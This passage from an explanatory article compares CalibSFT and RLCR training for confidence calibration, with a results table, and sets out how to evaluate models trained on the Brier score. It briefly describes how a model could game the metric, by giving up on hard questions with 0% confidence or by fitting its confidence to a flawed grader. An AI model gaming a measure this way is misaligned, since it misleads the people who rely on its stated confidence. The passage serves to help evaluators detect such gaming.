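| CalibSFT only | 46.4% | 0.292 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR only | 44.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 45.7% | 0.232 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

With CalibSFT alone, the Brier score and ECE improved greatly while AUROC fell. The model became less overconfident on average but worse at ranking its correct answers above its wrong ones. The original model's confidence would therefore have been more useful for deciding which answers to check.

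Adding RLCR improved both calibration and ranking. Wang and colleagues got similar results with four other reinforcement learning methods. On the general questions, a constant forecast would have scored about 0.25. None of the five methods beat that without CalibSFT, but all five did with it, though the best scored only 0.217. Average accuracy across the five methods rose by 1.5 points, so calibration improved without lowering accuracy here.

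### Testing a model trained on the Brier score

Training a model on the Brier score will probably improve its score on questions like those in its training. Other tests are needed to show how it improved and whether the improvement carries over to different kinds of questions.

The Brier score needs to be read alongside accuracy and the share of questions answered, which show whether the model has given up on hard questions. Otherwise, a model that gets everything wrong and always states 0% confidence would get a perfect Brier score on its own answers. Resolution or AUROC shows whether the model's stated confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones. Calibration also has to be tested on new kinds of question, because a model whose confidence scores better than a constant forecast on mathematics may score worse than a constant forecast on trivia.

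The tester should also count confident errors separately, since the Brier score is nearly the same for a wrong answer at 99% confidence as for one at 99.99%. RLCR trains stated confidence, so the tester should measure token probabilities and sampling agreement as well if anyone will rely on them.

Finally, the tester needs to check the grader's accuracy. If an automatic grader rejects every wrong answer but also one in ten correct ones, a model that is right 90% of the time scores best by stating 81% confidence, the chance that the grader will accept its answer. A test that uses the same grader would show perfect calibration, and only a more accurate grader would reveal that the model is underconfident.
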